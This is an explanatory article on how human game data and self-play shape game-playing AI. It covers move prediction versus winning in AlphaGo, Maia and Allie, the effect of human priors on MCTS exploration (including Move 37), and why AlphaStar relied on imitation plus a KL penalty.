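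There is little disagreement about what Go knowledge AlphaGo Zero was given. Silver and colleagues listed what they supplied: the rules, the board's grid, the symmetries, and a scoring method that works even if the game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. They left out a standard rule that had stopped all previous programs from filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

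The list covers only what someone would have to replace for a different game of the same general kind, so it omits tree search and convolution. AlphaZero gives this distinction some support, since it used the same training settings for Go, chess and shogi. Marcus replies that people still made choices for each game, such as dropping the symmetry procedure for chess because the game changes when the board is rotated. He also complained that the AlphaGo programs could not switch to another board size without retraining from scratch. KataGo has since overcome that limitation, and Jane Street reports that a single network can play well on a wide range of board sizes.

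The objection affects how far the result generalises, but it does not show that AlphaGo Zero depended on human games. Near the end of a game, a search can reach finished positions, whose exact result follows from the rules even if the network is still random. The network can learn to judge these late positions first, and then the earlier ones that lead to them. Exact rules and search gave AlphaGo Zero useful feedback almost from the start. In a task without a reliable simulator, a random start could fail for lack of feedback, and human examples might be much harder to replace.

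## Predicting human moves versus winning games

Within a day, AlphaGo Zero played better than the network that imitated human players, but it remained worse at predicting human moves. The usual measure of prediction, *move-matching accuracy*, is the share of positions in which the network's most probable move is the one the human played. Programs that improve on this measure also get stronger up to a point, after which better prediction no longer helps them win. The claim that human data limits a program's strength therefore depends partly on where that point lies.

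### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in strength

In 2016, the original AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0% of the moves in games by strong amateurs that it had not seen in training. The best earlier result from another research group was 44.4%. To test how accuracy related to playing strength, Silver and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, and had each one play without search against the network AlphaGo used in its matches.

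| Network | Human moves predicted | Games won against the match version |
|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% |
| 192 filters (match version) | 55.4% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% |
| 256 filters, averaged over eight board orientations | 57.0% | 69% |
| 192 filters, fewer input features, averaged over eight orientations | 55.7% | 32% |

In the first three rows, a 1.3-percentage-point gain in accuracy corresponded to a gain of roughly 220 Elo points. In the second-to-last row, averaging a network's predictions over rotations and reflections of the board raised accuracy by another 1.1 points but hardly affected strength. The network in the last row received only the stones and the recent moves, without hand-made features such as how many stones a move would capture. It predicted human moves slightly better than the match version but lost two-thirds of its games against that version.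 A likely reason is that accuracy counts every position equally, while a single mistake in a fight over captures can decide a game.

Changing the objective had a larger effect than any of these changes to the network. After one day of self-play, or about 1.3 million games, a copy of the imitation network won more than 80% of its games against the original, with neither using search. Both networks had the same design and had learned from the same human games, so the gain came from training to win.

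### Why the two goals part

A policy network gives each move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the scores, and for both kinds of training the average adjustment has a simple formula:

imitation: change in the score of move a ∝ q(a) − p(a)

RL: change in the score of move a ∝ p(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

Here q(a) is how often people play the move, p(a) is the network's probability for it, r(a) is the average result after it, and r̄ is the average result over all the moves the network might play. Imitation stops adjusting the scores when the network's probabilities equal the human frequencies. RL keeps adjusting them as long as the network sometimes plays moves with worse average results than others.

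Suppose a position has three moves, only one of which wins, and people find the winning move 70% of the time. The adjustments to that move's score are:

| Network's probability for the winning move | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (random play) | +0.37 | +0.44 |
| 70% (same as people) | 0 | +0.42 |
| 90% | −0.20 | +0.18 |

Training a network to predict human moves and training it to win games both improve its play at first if it starts out playing randomly, because people play the good move more often than the bad ones. The two objectives conflict once the network finds the good move more than 70% of the time, the rate at which the players find it, because imitation would then train the network to make more mistakes. If the players were experts who found the move 99% of the time, the objectives would be compatible for almost all of training.

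Move-matching accuracy measures how often a network's first choice is the move a person played, so it doesn't change when the network only becomes more confident in that choice. If 70% of people play the winning move in a position, a network that gives that move a probability of 90% or even 100% still matches 70% of their moves. Accuracy falls only if the network's first choice changes to a move people play less often. That happens when the most popular human move is a mistake and the network learns to avoid it, but it can also happen when two moves are equally good. If people play one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%, a self-play program that settles on the second will match fewer human moves without being any stronger or weaker.

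### AlphaGo Zero and professional games

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues tested three networks on professional games. Each network predicted both the next move and the winner.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

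The 54.3% comes from different test games than those used in 2016, so it does not mean that imitation had become worse. The new imitation network predicted 60.4% of moves in amateur games like those it had trained on.

The 40-block network was the stronger of the two self-play networks and also the more human-like, so a program's distance from human play is not a measure of its strength. Because the two runs differed in both network size and training time, they can't establish that self-play programs generally become more human-like as they improve, but they do rule out that such programs always become less so.

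Silver and colleagues take AlphaGo Zero's lower prediction accuracy and greater strength as a sign that it may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. The smaller self-play network matched about nine-tenths as many professional moves as the imitation network, although it had never seen a human game. The imitation network was trained on amateur games, so one trained on professional games would probably have had a larger lead. Still, much of what professionals play seems to be what a program finds when it is trained only to win. The new corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer are better evidence of a difference in strategy.

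The superhuman program disagrees with professionals about half the time, but this does not mean that professionals play the wrong move that often. Several moves may be equally good, and the figures describe the network's first choice, before any search. Without search, the 40-block network was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program and slightly below AlphaGo Fan, so some of its disagreements with professionals were presumably its own mistakes.

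The last column of the table gives the squared error in predicting the winners of professional games, where always predicting an even game would score 0.25. Both self-play networks predicted the winners better than the imitation network did. Silver and colleagues wrote in the main text of their preprint that supervised learning was better at predicting the outcomes, which contradicts their own table. They probably meant professional moves, which the imitation network did predict better.

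Self-play's advantage at predicting winners may come more from having more data than from understanding the game better. All the positions in a game share one result, so a network trained on too few games can memorise who won each one. In 2016, a network trained on complete human games had about twice the error on new games as on its training games. To avoid this, Silver and colleagues gave the result only 1% of its normal weight when they trained the 2017 imitation network. AlphaGo Zero's training could give the result full weight because it used millions of self-play games.

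The stronger self-play network was very slightly worse at predicting winners. The difference may be noise, or it may arise because a position that one side would almost always win when AlphaGo Zero plays itself may still be close to even between two people.

### Maia and the chess engines

The relationship between prediction and strength is easier to study in chess, because Lichess has an enormous number of games by players at every level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) used these games to train Maia, a set of nine networks that imitate players of different strengths. Each network was trained on 12 million games from one 100-point rating band, with the bands starting at 1100, 1200 and so on up to 1900. Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability, without search.

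The researchers compared Maia with Stockfish, which was limited to looking a certain number of moves ahead, and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero that learns by self-play. They tested the programs on about 500,000 positions from each rating band. They excluded each player's first five moves, which people often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The table gives each program's accuracy in the band where it did best.

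| Program | Best accuracy | Rating band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, middling version | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

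Leela, which was trained without any human games, became much more human-like as it got stronger. Stockfish did not follow this pattern. It matched fewer human moves at depth 5 than at depth 1, and it matched them at nearly the same rate at depths 11 and 15, even though it was considerably stronger at depth 15.

Making an engine weaker does not make it play like a weak person. Every version of Stockfish was best at predicting the moves of the strongest players in the test, and even for fairly weak players, the most accurate version of Stockfish was one of its strongest. A typical version of Leela was about equally accurate at all levels. Each Maia network, by contrast, was most accurate for players near the level of those it had learned from.

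Engines and humans choose different moves partly because people are inconsistent. The strongest Leela chose the same move as Maia 1900 in 63% of positions but matched at most 46% of real players' moves. It therefore agreed with the typical human choice much more often than with individual players' moves. This fits the voting argument for imitation, since individual errors lower the match rate even where the most popular move is good.

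A model trained to imitate people also learns their errors. Maia predicted people's moves better than Leela did at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. Training a program to win doesn't reward it for learning which blunders people tend to make.

### A search that is stronger and more human

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the models that best predict strong players' moves play worse than those players. The chess model Maia 1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitates, except perhaps in very fast games. The paper also reports that Go programs that imitate top players have not got past the middle expert ranks on online servers.

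"Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search" tries to close the gap between predicting human moves and winning games by adding a small tree search, with 50 simulations per move, to networks trained only on human games. A constant, c, controls how closely the search follows the imitation network. A very large c reproduces the network's choices, while a small c gives more weight to the search's estimates of who is winning. The chess network was Maia, and the Go network was trained on about 73,000 professional games.

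| Setting | Chess: moves matched | Chess: wins against imitation alone | Go: moves matched | Go: wins against imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

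The chess columns are for Maia 1900 and players in its own rating band. As c falls from 10 to 2, the program gets stronger and matches more human moves. Below 2, it keeps getting stronger but matches fewer human moves, and at 0.5 it predicts people worse than it did without search. At c = 2, search added about 340 Elo points in each game and improved the predictions. None of this strength came from self-play, since the networks' estimates of who was winning also came from human games.

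When moves were sampled less randomly, at a temperature of 0.3, the searching program still scored 86% of the points in chess and 85% in Go, so random move choices do not fully explain its wins. Jacob and colleagues did not play their programs against people, so the size of the improvement against human opponents is uncertain.

They attribute the better predictions to people also looking ahead, and the evidence for this is fairly good. At the best setting, search added only 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, but 1.1 points for those around 1900. For the stronger players, the gain rose from about 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games, where players have more time to plan. Search guided by a good human policy can therefore supply part of what the imitation network fails to learn about strong players.

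McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found instead that adding search to Maia lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The results probably differ at least partly because the two searches could depart from the human policy by different amounts. When Jacob and colleagues set c too low, they also lost accuracy, by as much as 3.7 points for the weakest players.

Three self-play networks from KataGo, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the moves in professional Go games, compared with 57.8% for the imitation network. The two larger networks had the same match rate, so in Go, too, a program can become stronger without matching human moves more or less often.

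### Allie and Maia-3

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea in Allie, a transformer trained on 91 million Lichess games that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie predicts how long a person would think about a move and searches more in positions where people would think longer. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600, the average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' was 49 Elo points. Although it learned only from human games, it roughly matched players rated 2500, who are in the top 0.4% on Lichess.

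*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which had the best published accuracy at predicting human moves as of May 2026. The paper compared Maia-3 with earlier programs on the same 884,049 positions.

| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
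| Maia, using the network nearest each player's rating | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that had no specific training in chess as far as Zhang and colleagues knew, predicted human moves better than the first two versions of Maia. This may be partly because it was given the earlier moves of the game, which Maia and Maia-2 were not. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. A perfect player would have almost no use for this information, because the best move depends on the current position and a few facts such as whether castling is still legal. But earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, and they improved predictions most for weaker players.

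Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy in predicting the moves of weak and average players has nearly reached its limit, at around 50%, because their play is so inconsistent. Predictions for strong players had much more room to improve. Maia-3 beat Allie without search by up to 5 percentage points at very high ratings, and larger networks helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones. This makes sense if strong players are more consistent and predicting their moves takes more chess knowledge. Learning to imitate strong players is closer to learning to win than learning to imitate beginners.

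Monroe and colleagues also trained the same type of network on games that Leela had played against itself. Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with this network than with an earlier one of about the same size, and versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". The evidence supports this for the network's design, but Maia-3 and the new Leela network had separate weights and different training data, so each learned only one of the two tasks.

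## How a human prior steers tree search

Jacob and colleagues controlled how closely their search followed human play by changing one constant, c. AlphaGo's search has the same constant. This constant and the length of the search largely determine whether the program ever examines a move that people rarely play.

### The selection rule

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, one *simulation* at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves in the tree until it reaches a position the search has not evaluated yet. The program estimates who is winning there and updates the average value of every move along the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it visited most often.

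At each position on the way down, the search takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average result of the simulations that went through this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
- P is the move's *prior*, the probability that the policy network gives it.
- N is the number of simulations that have chosen a move from this position.
- n is the number of those simulations that chose this particular move.
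- c is a constant that sets how much the second term counts.

The second term is an exploration bonus. It favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. In the 2016 version of AlphaGo, the prior P came from the network that imitated human players, and Silver and colleagues set c to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero used the same rule with priors from its own self-play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the variant that Leela Chess Zero uses.

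If every move has the same estimated value (Q), the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. It departs from the human prior only where it finds a difference in value, which it can't do for a move it has never tried.

### A good move with a low prior

Suppose that the best move in a position has a prior of 0.0001 and the search has not tried it yet. With c = 5, the bonus after 1,600 simulations, as many as AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training, is

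5 × 0.0001 × √1,600 / (1 + 0) = 0.02

After a million simulations it is 0.5.

Whether that is enough depends on how good the other moves look. In AlphaGo Zero, an untried move starts with a Q of 0. If one familiar move has the rest of the prior and its Q stays constant, the rule gives these results.

| Q of the familiar move | Simulations before the search first tries the rare move |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | about 560 |
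| 0 | about 10,000 |
| +0.2 | about 180,000 |
| +0.5 | about 1,020,000 |

A search with 1,600 simulations would therefore try the rare move only if the familiar one already looked bad. KataGo rules out even that case by giving untried moves a starting value up to 0.2 below its estimate for the current position. With the full 0.2 gap and KataGo's c of 1.1, the search would need more than three million simulations before trying the rare move.

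For this move, the human prior is worse than no prior at all. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so weighting them equally would give each one 0.004, which is 40 times what the human prior gives this move. But 1,600 simulations spread evenly over 250 moves come to about six each, too few to look far ahead. A human prior lets the search go much deeper into the moves people consider, but it may make the search miss a good move that people overlook.

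Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, analysed an earlier version of the rule for repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. He proved that the total loss from not always choosing the best option is at most

(17/M) × √(n × ln n)

where n is now the number of trials and M is the weight that the predictor gives the best option. Halving that weight doubles the bound. Rosin also showed that some options never get a trial in a short run. If one option has a weight of 0.5, for example, his rule will not try any option with a weight below about 0.008 in 1,600 trials. The exact numbers don't carry over to AlphaGo, because Rosin's rule subtracts a penalty for a low weight instead of adding a bonus for a high one.

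### A KL penalty that fades

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the search's visit frequencies approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) × Q(a) − λ × D(P‖y), with λ = c√N / (A + N)

Here A is the number of legal moves and D is the KL divergence. The search therefore applies a KL penalty for leaving the prior, and this penalty fades as the search continues. With 250 legal moves and c = 5, its weight λ is about 0.11 after 1,600 simulations and 0.005 after a million. AlphaStar's penalty lasted throughout training.

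The direction of the divergence also matters. Suppose the rare move is worth 0.5, all the others are worth 0.2, and the search has these values from the start. The formula would then give the rare move about 64% of the visits, even with only 1,600 simulations. With the divergence reversed, D(y‖P), a penalty of the same weight would give it 0.16%. So the penalty built into tree search does little to hold back a rare move once its value is known.

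The actual search can miss that value, because the rare move keeps its starting Q of 0 until its first visit, which may never come. Grill and colleagues list this among the reasons AlphaZero's search works poorly with few simulations. They propose replacing the visit counts with the formula's exact solution, which was much less sensitive to the number of simulations in their experiments.

Gumbel AlphaZero is another remedy for small searches. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that the algorithm samples a set of candidate moves without replacement and then eliminates the weaker ones in rounds. This guarantees that the search improves on the prior even with few simulations. But it samples according to the prior, so a move with a prior probability of 0.0001 would still rarely be a candidate.

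### Random noise in training

The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's self-play gave unlikely moves a better chance. It changed the priors in the current position, though not further down the tree, to

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

Here p is the network's probability, and η is the move's random weight. The random weights sum to 1 over all the moves, and most are close to zero. If the rare move gets a weight of 0.1, its prior rises from 0.0001 to about 0.025, and its bonus at 1,600 simulations rises from 0.02 to about 5. If a familiar move is worth 0.2, the search would first try the rare move after about 50 simulations instead of 180,000.

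On a nearly empty board, only about two moves per position draw a weight that large, so any particular move has roughly a 0.6% chance, which is often enough over millions of games. If the move turns out well, the search visits it more, and the network learns from the visit counts to give it a higher prior. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithms, so it could presumably correct a human prior that was too low in the same way.

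One visit may not be enough to identify a good move, however. In informal tests of KataGo, David Wu of Jane Street observed that the first evaluation of a good move could be negative, and the search then dropped it. He therefore made the search give every move it had tried at least once a minimum of √(2 × P × N) visits. For a move with a noisy prior (P) of 0.025 in a search of 600 simulations (N), the minimum is about five. Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, so KataGo removes the extra visits from the training data unless the move proves good.

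Wu notes that when training uses too few simulations, the search usually stays close to the prior, so the policy improves slowly. A program that started from human games and trained with a small search could therefore keep human habits for a long time, even without an explicit KL penalty.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known case of tree search overriding a human prior. In its account of the March 2016 match, Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. The estimate presumably came from the policy network trained to predict human moves. AlphaGo won the game.

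Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Lee Sedol had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but he says on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page that the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

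The selection rule helps explain the choice. A million simulations are enough for a move with a prior of 0.0001 to earn a bonus of 0.5. The 2016 paper reports about 1,000 simulations per second for each processor thread, so 48 processors running one thread each would need about 20 seconds to complete a million. The version that played Lee Sedol ran on many machines and had two hours for the game.

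The prior used in the search may have been quite different, though, because AlphaGo first adjusted the network's probabilities using a parameter set to 0.67. The paper calls this parameter a temperature but writes it as an exponent. Before rescaling, a probability of 0.0001 would rise to about 0.002 if 0.67 was an exponent, or fall to about 0.000001 if it was a temperature. The exponent reading makes it much easier to see how the search came to try the move.

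Human data made the search unlikely to try the move. Once the search had tried it, evidence that the move was good could come from self-play, because the value network in this version had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself.

Move 37 clearly shows that a system started from human games can play moves that people would hardly consider, which refutes the strongest form of the ceiling claim. The move is weaker evidence against the claim that human data makes such moves rarer, because nobody knows how many equally good moves the search missed.

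AlphaGo's search may have missed Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game. Google gave the move the same 1-in-10,000 chance of being played, and it led to AlphaGo's only loss of the match. The search also uses the human prior for the opponent's replies, and positions further down the tree get fewer simulations. In a position that 10,000 simulations have reached, a reply with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.05. AlphaGo could easily have overlooked such a reply, although Google does not say in its account whether this is why AlphaGo lost.

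### Why the weaker player made the better guide

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the prior for its search came from the imitation network than when it came from the RL network, a copy of the imitation network improved by self-play. This was true even though the RL network won more than 80% of games between the two. They write that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas RL optimises for the single best move.

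The rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a position has two plausible moves and the policy favors the wrong one, which has a Q of 0.2. If the policy gives the wrong move 60% and the right move 40%, the search tries the right move on its second simulation. If the split is 99% to 1%, the search needs about 150 simulations to reach the right move. Many positions in a search tree never get 150 visits, so an overconfident prior can keep the search from finding good moves even when the prior's first choice is usually right.

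Other results in the 2016 paper confirm that a network's strength without search is a poor guide to its usefulness in search. When Silver and colleagues tested their imitation networks of different sizes in the full program, again against the match version, the networks ranked differently than they had without search.

| Imitation network | Games won without search | Games won with search | Time per evaluation |
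|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters (match version) | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 filters | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, averaged over eight orientations | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

Speed explains much of this pattern, because a slower network allows fewer simulations. But it can't explain why the imitation network guided search better than the RL network, since the two had the same structure.

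Diversity is a plausible explanation, but the paper doesn't test it. One test would have been to flatten the RL network's probabilities and see whether it then guided the search as well as the imitation network. The paper also doesn't report the size of the imitation network's advantage.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) supports the general idea, arguing that exploration guided by a prior helps only if the prior spreads its probability over several promising moves. A network trained to copy a single best move in each position would not do this. But the paper's example of a suitably broad prior is Leela's network, which learned from self-play rather than human games. It was trained to match the search's visit counts, which stay spread out wherever several moves look reasonable.

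Tree search can get a useful range of candidate moves without human data. The 2016 RL network learned only from wins and losses, and this kind of training keeps pushing probability towards whichever move scores best. AlphaGo Zero learned from visit counts, as Leela does, and its search worked very well without a human prior.

In 2016, self-play was already the better source of training data for judging positions. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on the RL policy's games than with one based on the imitation policy. The strongest version therefore used human games to suggest moves and self-play to evaluate the resulting positions.

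## Why AlphaStar needed human games

AlphaGo's search could correct its human prior by simulating moves that people rarely play. AlphaStar did not use search, because search needs an accurate model of the game and the available models of StarCraft are imperfect. It could learn only from what its policy did in actual games, so it could not discover a good strategy that the policy never tried.

### Why random play fails

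In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases, train armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent does. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when the program will next observe the game. Together these give about 10^26 choices at each step, though many have nearly the same effect. The result, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, comes only at the end.

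Human data can greatly improve an agent's odds of completing a long plan. If a plan requires 20 correct choices in a row, with one correct option out of ten each time, random play succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts. If imitating people has raised the probability of each correct choice to one half, the plan succeeds about once in a million attempts.

DeepMind's early experiments from random weights went badly. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that released the game as a test environment for RL, describes agents that trained for 600 million steps against the easiest built-in opponent. The researchers tried three network designs, with 100 runs of each, and none of the agents learned to win a single game. The most successful one played Terran, a race whose buildings can fly, and lifted its buildings out of reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. When the researchers rewarded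 the game's running score instead of the result, most agents let their first workers keep mining and built nothing.

Those agents had to select units by clicking on the screen, as people do. AlphaStar used a "raw" interface that let it pick units from a list. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) compares the number of possible actions in a small task, building up an economy at the start of a game. There are about 3.5 × 10^16 with the human-style interface, 16.8 million with the raw one, and three if each complete operation, such as building a worker, counts as one action. How hard it is to explore therefore depends on how the designers define an action as well as on the game. But even with the raw interface, a random start did not work for AlphaStar.

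A program that already plays reasonably well can also get stuck. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds air units and uses them clumsily, it wins less often, so RL makes it less likely to build them again. To discover that air units are good, the program would have to build them and control them well over thousands of steps. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as a vicious cycle, in which a valid strategy looks less and less effective because the agent has abandoned it.

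### How AlphaStar used human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It trained one network for each of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) to predict every part of the player's next action. Each network also received a summary of the player's strategy, called *z*, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In 10% of cases the researchers blanked out *z*, so the networks also learned to play without it.

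This stage was mainly meant to produce variety. The resulting imitator could build every unit in the game, and its strategy varied from game to game. Its average rating on Battle.net, the game's official online service, was 3,699, above 84% of players.

Every agent then started RL from the imitator's weights and received a KL penalty for moving away from the imitator's action probabilities. This penalty can keep an agent trying a strategy it is still bad at. Suppose that people choose air units in 10% of games, and that the agent wins 50% of its games with ground units but only 20% with air units. Without the penalty, RL would push the share of air units towards zero. With it, the best policy weights the human probabilities by e^(reward/β), as in the Nim puzzle. If a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1 and β is 0.3, the agent still chooses air units in about 1.5% of games.

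If that practice raises the win rate with air units to 70%, the learner comes to choose them in about 30% of games and stays at that level. It then wins 56% of its games, although it could win 70% by always choosing air units. So a permanent penalty can make it possible to discover a strategy but then prevent the learner from using it fully.

AlphaStar's training also included an entropy bonus, a standard reward for varied choices. This is mathematically the same as a KL penalty towards a policy that chooses uniformly at random. In StarCraft, random variation mostly produces useless actions, whereas human players vary largely among plans that work at least some of the time.

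During RL, the main agents also earned extra reward for following a z from a human game. For the build order, this reward depended on the *edit distance* between the agent's sequence and the human's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. If the human built two workers and then a barracks, and the agent built one worker and then a barracks, the distance is 1. Each extra reward was active only 25% of the time. In some training games, and in its rated games against people, the agent received no z and could choose its own strategy.

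Human play also influenced the opponents AlphaStar trained against. Three *main agents*, one for each race, trained to beat everyone in the league. Three *main exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six *league exploiters* did the same for the league as a whole. A main exploiter was reset to the imitator's weights once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps. A league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset each time it added a copy of itself to the league. The main agents were never reset, but throughout their training they played opponents that had recently restarted from human play.

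### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the first few uses of human data in a smaller setup with one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and no exploiters. They stopped RL after ten billion steps, roughly a twentieth of what a main agent received in the full 44-day run. They estimated each rating from 11,000 games, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the built-in Very Easy and Elite bots are rated 418 and 603.

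In the paper's formula for converting these ratings into win rates, the e is probably a mistake for 10, as it is in the AlphaGo Zero paper. With e, the Elite bot would lose 18% of its games to a bot that does nothing, compared with 3% with 10. The imitator would beat the Elite bot 70% of the time with e and 87% with 10. Its actual win rate was 87% before its final training and 96% after. The table gives both conversions.

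| Version | Elo | Expected score against the row above, with 10 | With e |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 | – | – |
| Imitation only | 936 | 99% | 88% |
| RL from the imitator's weights | 1,020 | 62% | 55% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 90% | 72% |
| The same, with z | 1,540 | 69% | 59% |

Without human data, AlphaStar would be expected to score only 18% against the Very Easy bot if the Elo formula uses base 10, or 34% if it uses base e. This strongly supports the claim that AlphaStar needed human data with this amount of training. It doesn't show that a program starting from random play would fail whatever its reward and however long it trained. Vinyals and colleagues mention OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program that trained on hand-designed rewards.

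RL that started from the imitator's weights did far better than RL from a random start, but it improved on the imitator by only 84 points. In Go, by contrast, a copy of AlphaGo's imitation network won more than 80% of its games against the original after a day of self-play without any KL penalty. In StarCraft, the penalty added 380 points, well over half of the 604 that separate the best version from imitation alone. Good initial weights were evidently not enough, because RL could quickly lose what was useful in them. DeepMind likewise says that making sure agents "keep exploring" human strategies was key to AlphaStar's performance.

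Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. Doubling the number of actions AlphaStar could take per minute lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411. The researchers suggest that the agent may have focused more on refining its control of individual fights and less on learning diverse strategies. RL seems to reinforce whatever improvements are easiest to find, and the penalty limits how much of its repertoire the agent loses as it trains.

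The contribution of each component is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers added the components in a fixed order, so z might have added more than 140 points if it had come before the penalty. They also didn't test the penalty with random initial weights. Playing 11,000 games makes a rating precise, but it doesn't measure how much the rating would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

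The test opponents could also have favoured agents trained with the penalty. They included agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, along with 40 early agents from AlphaStar's league. All of them had started from human play, so an agent that stayed close to human strategies was probably better prepared for them. However, the choice of opponents can't explain why the version without human data failed, since it was rated only 149 points above a bot that does nothing.

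Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Part of this gain may come from resetting the exploiters to the human-imitating weights, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of having opponents that look for weaknesses.

### Evidence for a ceiling

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's ratings on Battle.net were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. The three ratings average more than 2,300 points above the imitator's. Under Blizzard's rating model, a player with that lead should win more than 99.9% of games. The KL penalty toward the imitator's policy clearly did not keep AlphaStar near the imitator's strength.

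AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players but could not beat the best player in the world, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told the magazine that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

In its final training, the imitator learned from games won by players rated above 6,200, so AlphaStar ended up about as strong as the best players it had learned from. It therefore doesn't show that a program can start from human play and become superhuman at StarCraft. AlphaGo Master, which also started from human games, became much stronger than the players it learned from.

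AlphaStar's failure to become superhuman is only weak evidence that human data held it back. It was in the top 0.5% of players after 27 days of training and in the top 0.15% after 44, so it might have improved further with more. It also played with a limited camera view and limits on its actions. In December 2018, an earlier version without the camera restriction and with looser limits on its actions won all ten of its games against two professionals, one of whom was not playing his usual race. A prototype that used a camera then lost a follow-up game.

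The team said the human prior kept AlphaStar from exploiting its interface's extra abilities, which would be more direct evidence for a ceiling. Liu disputes that it left those abilities unused. In the Protoss games he analysed, AlphaStar made 124 effective actions per minute, excluding camera movements, compared with 78 for its opponents. He also argues that some of its aggressive tactics relied on more precise control than people can achieve. If he is right, human data restrained AlphaStar less than its designers believed.

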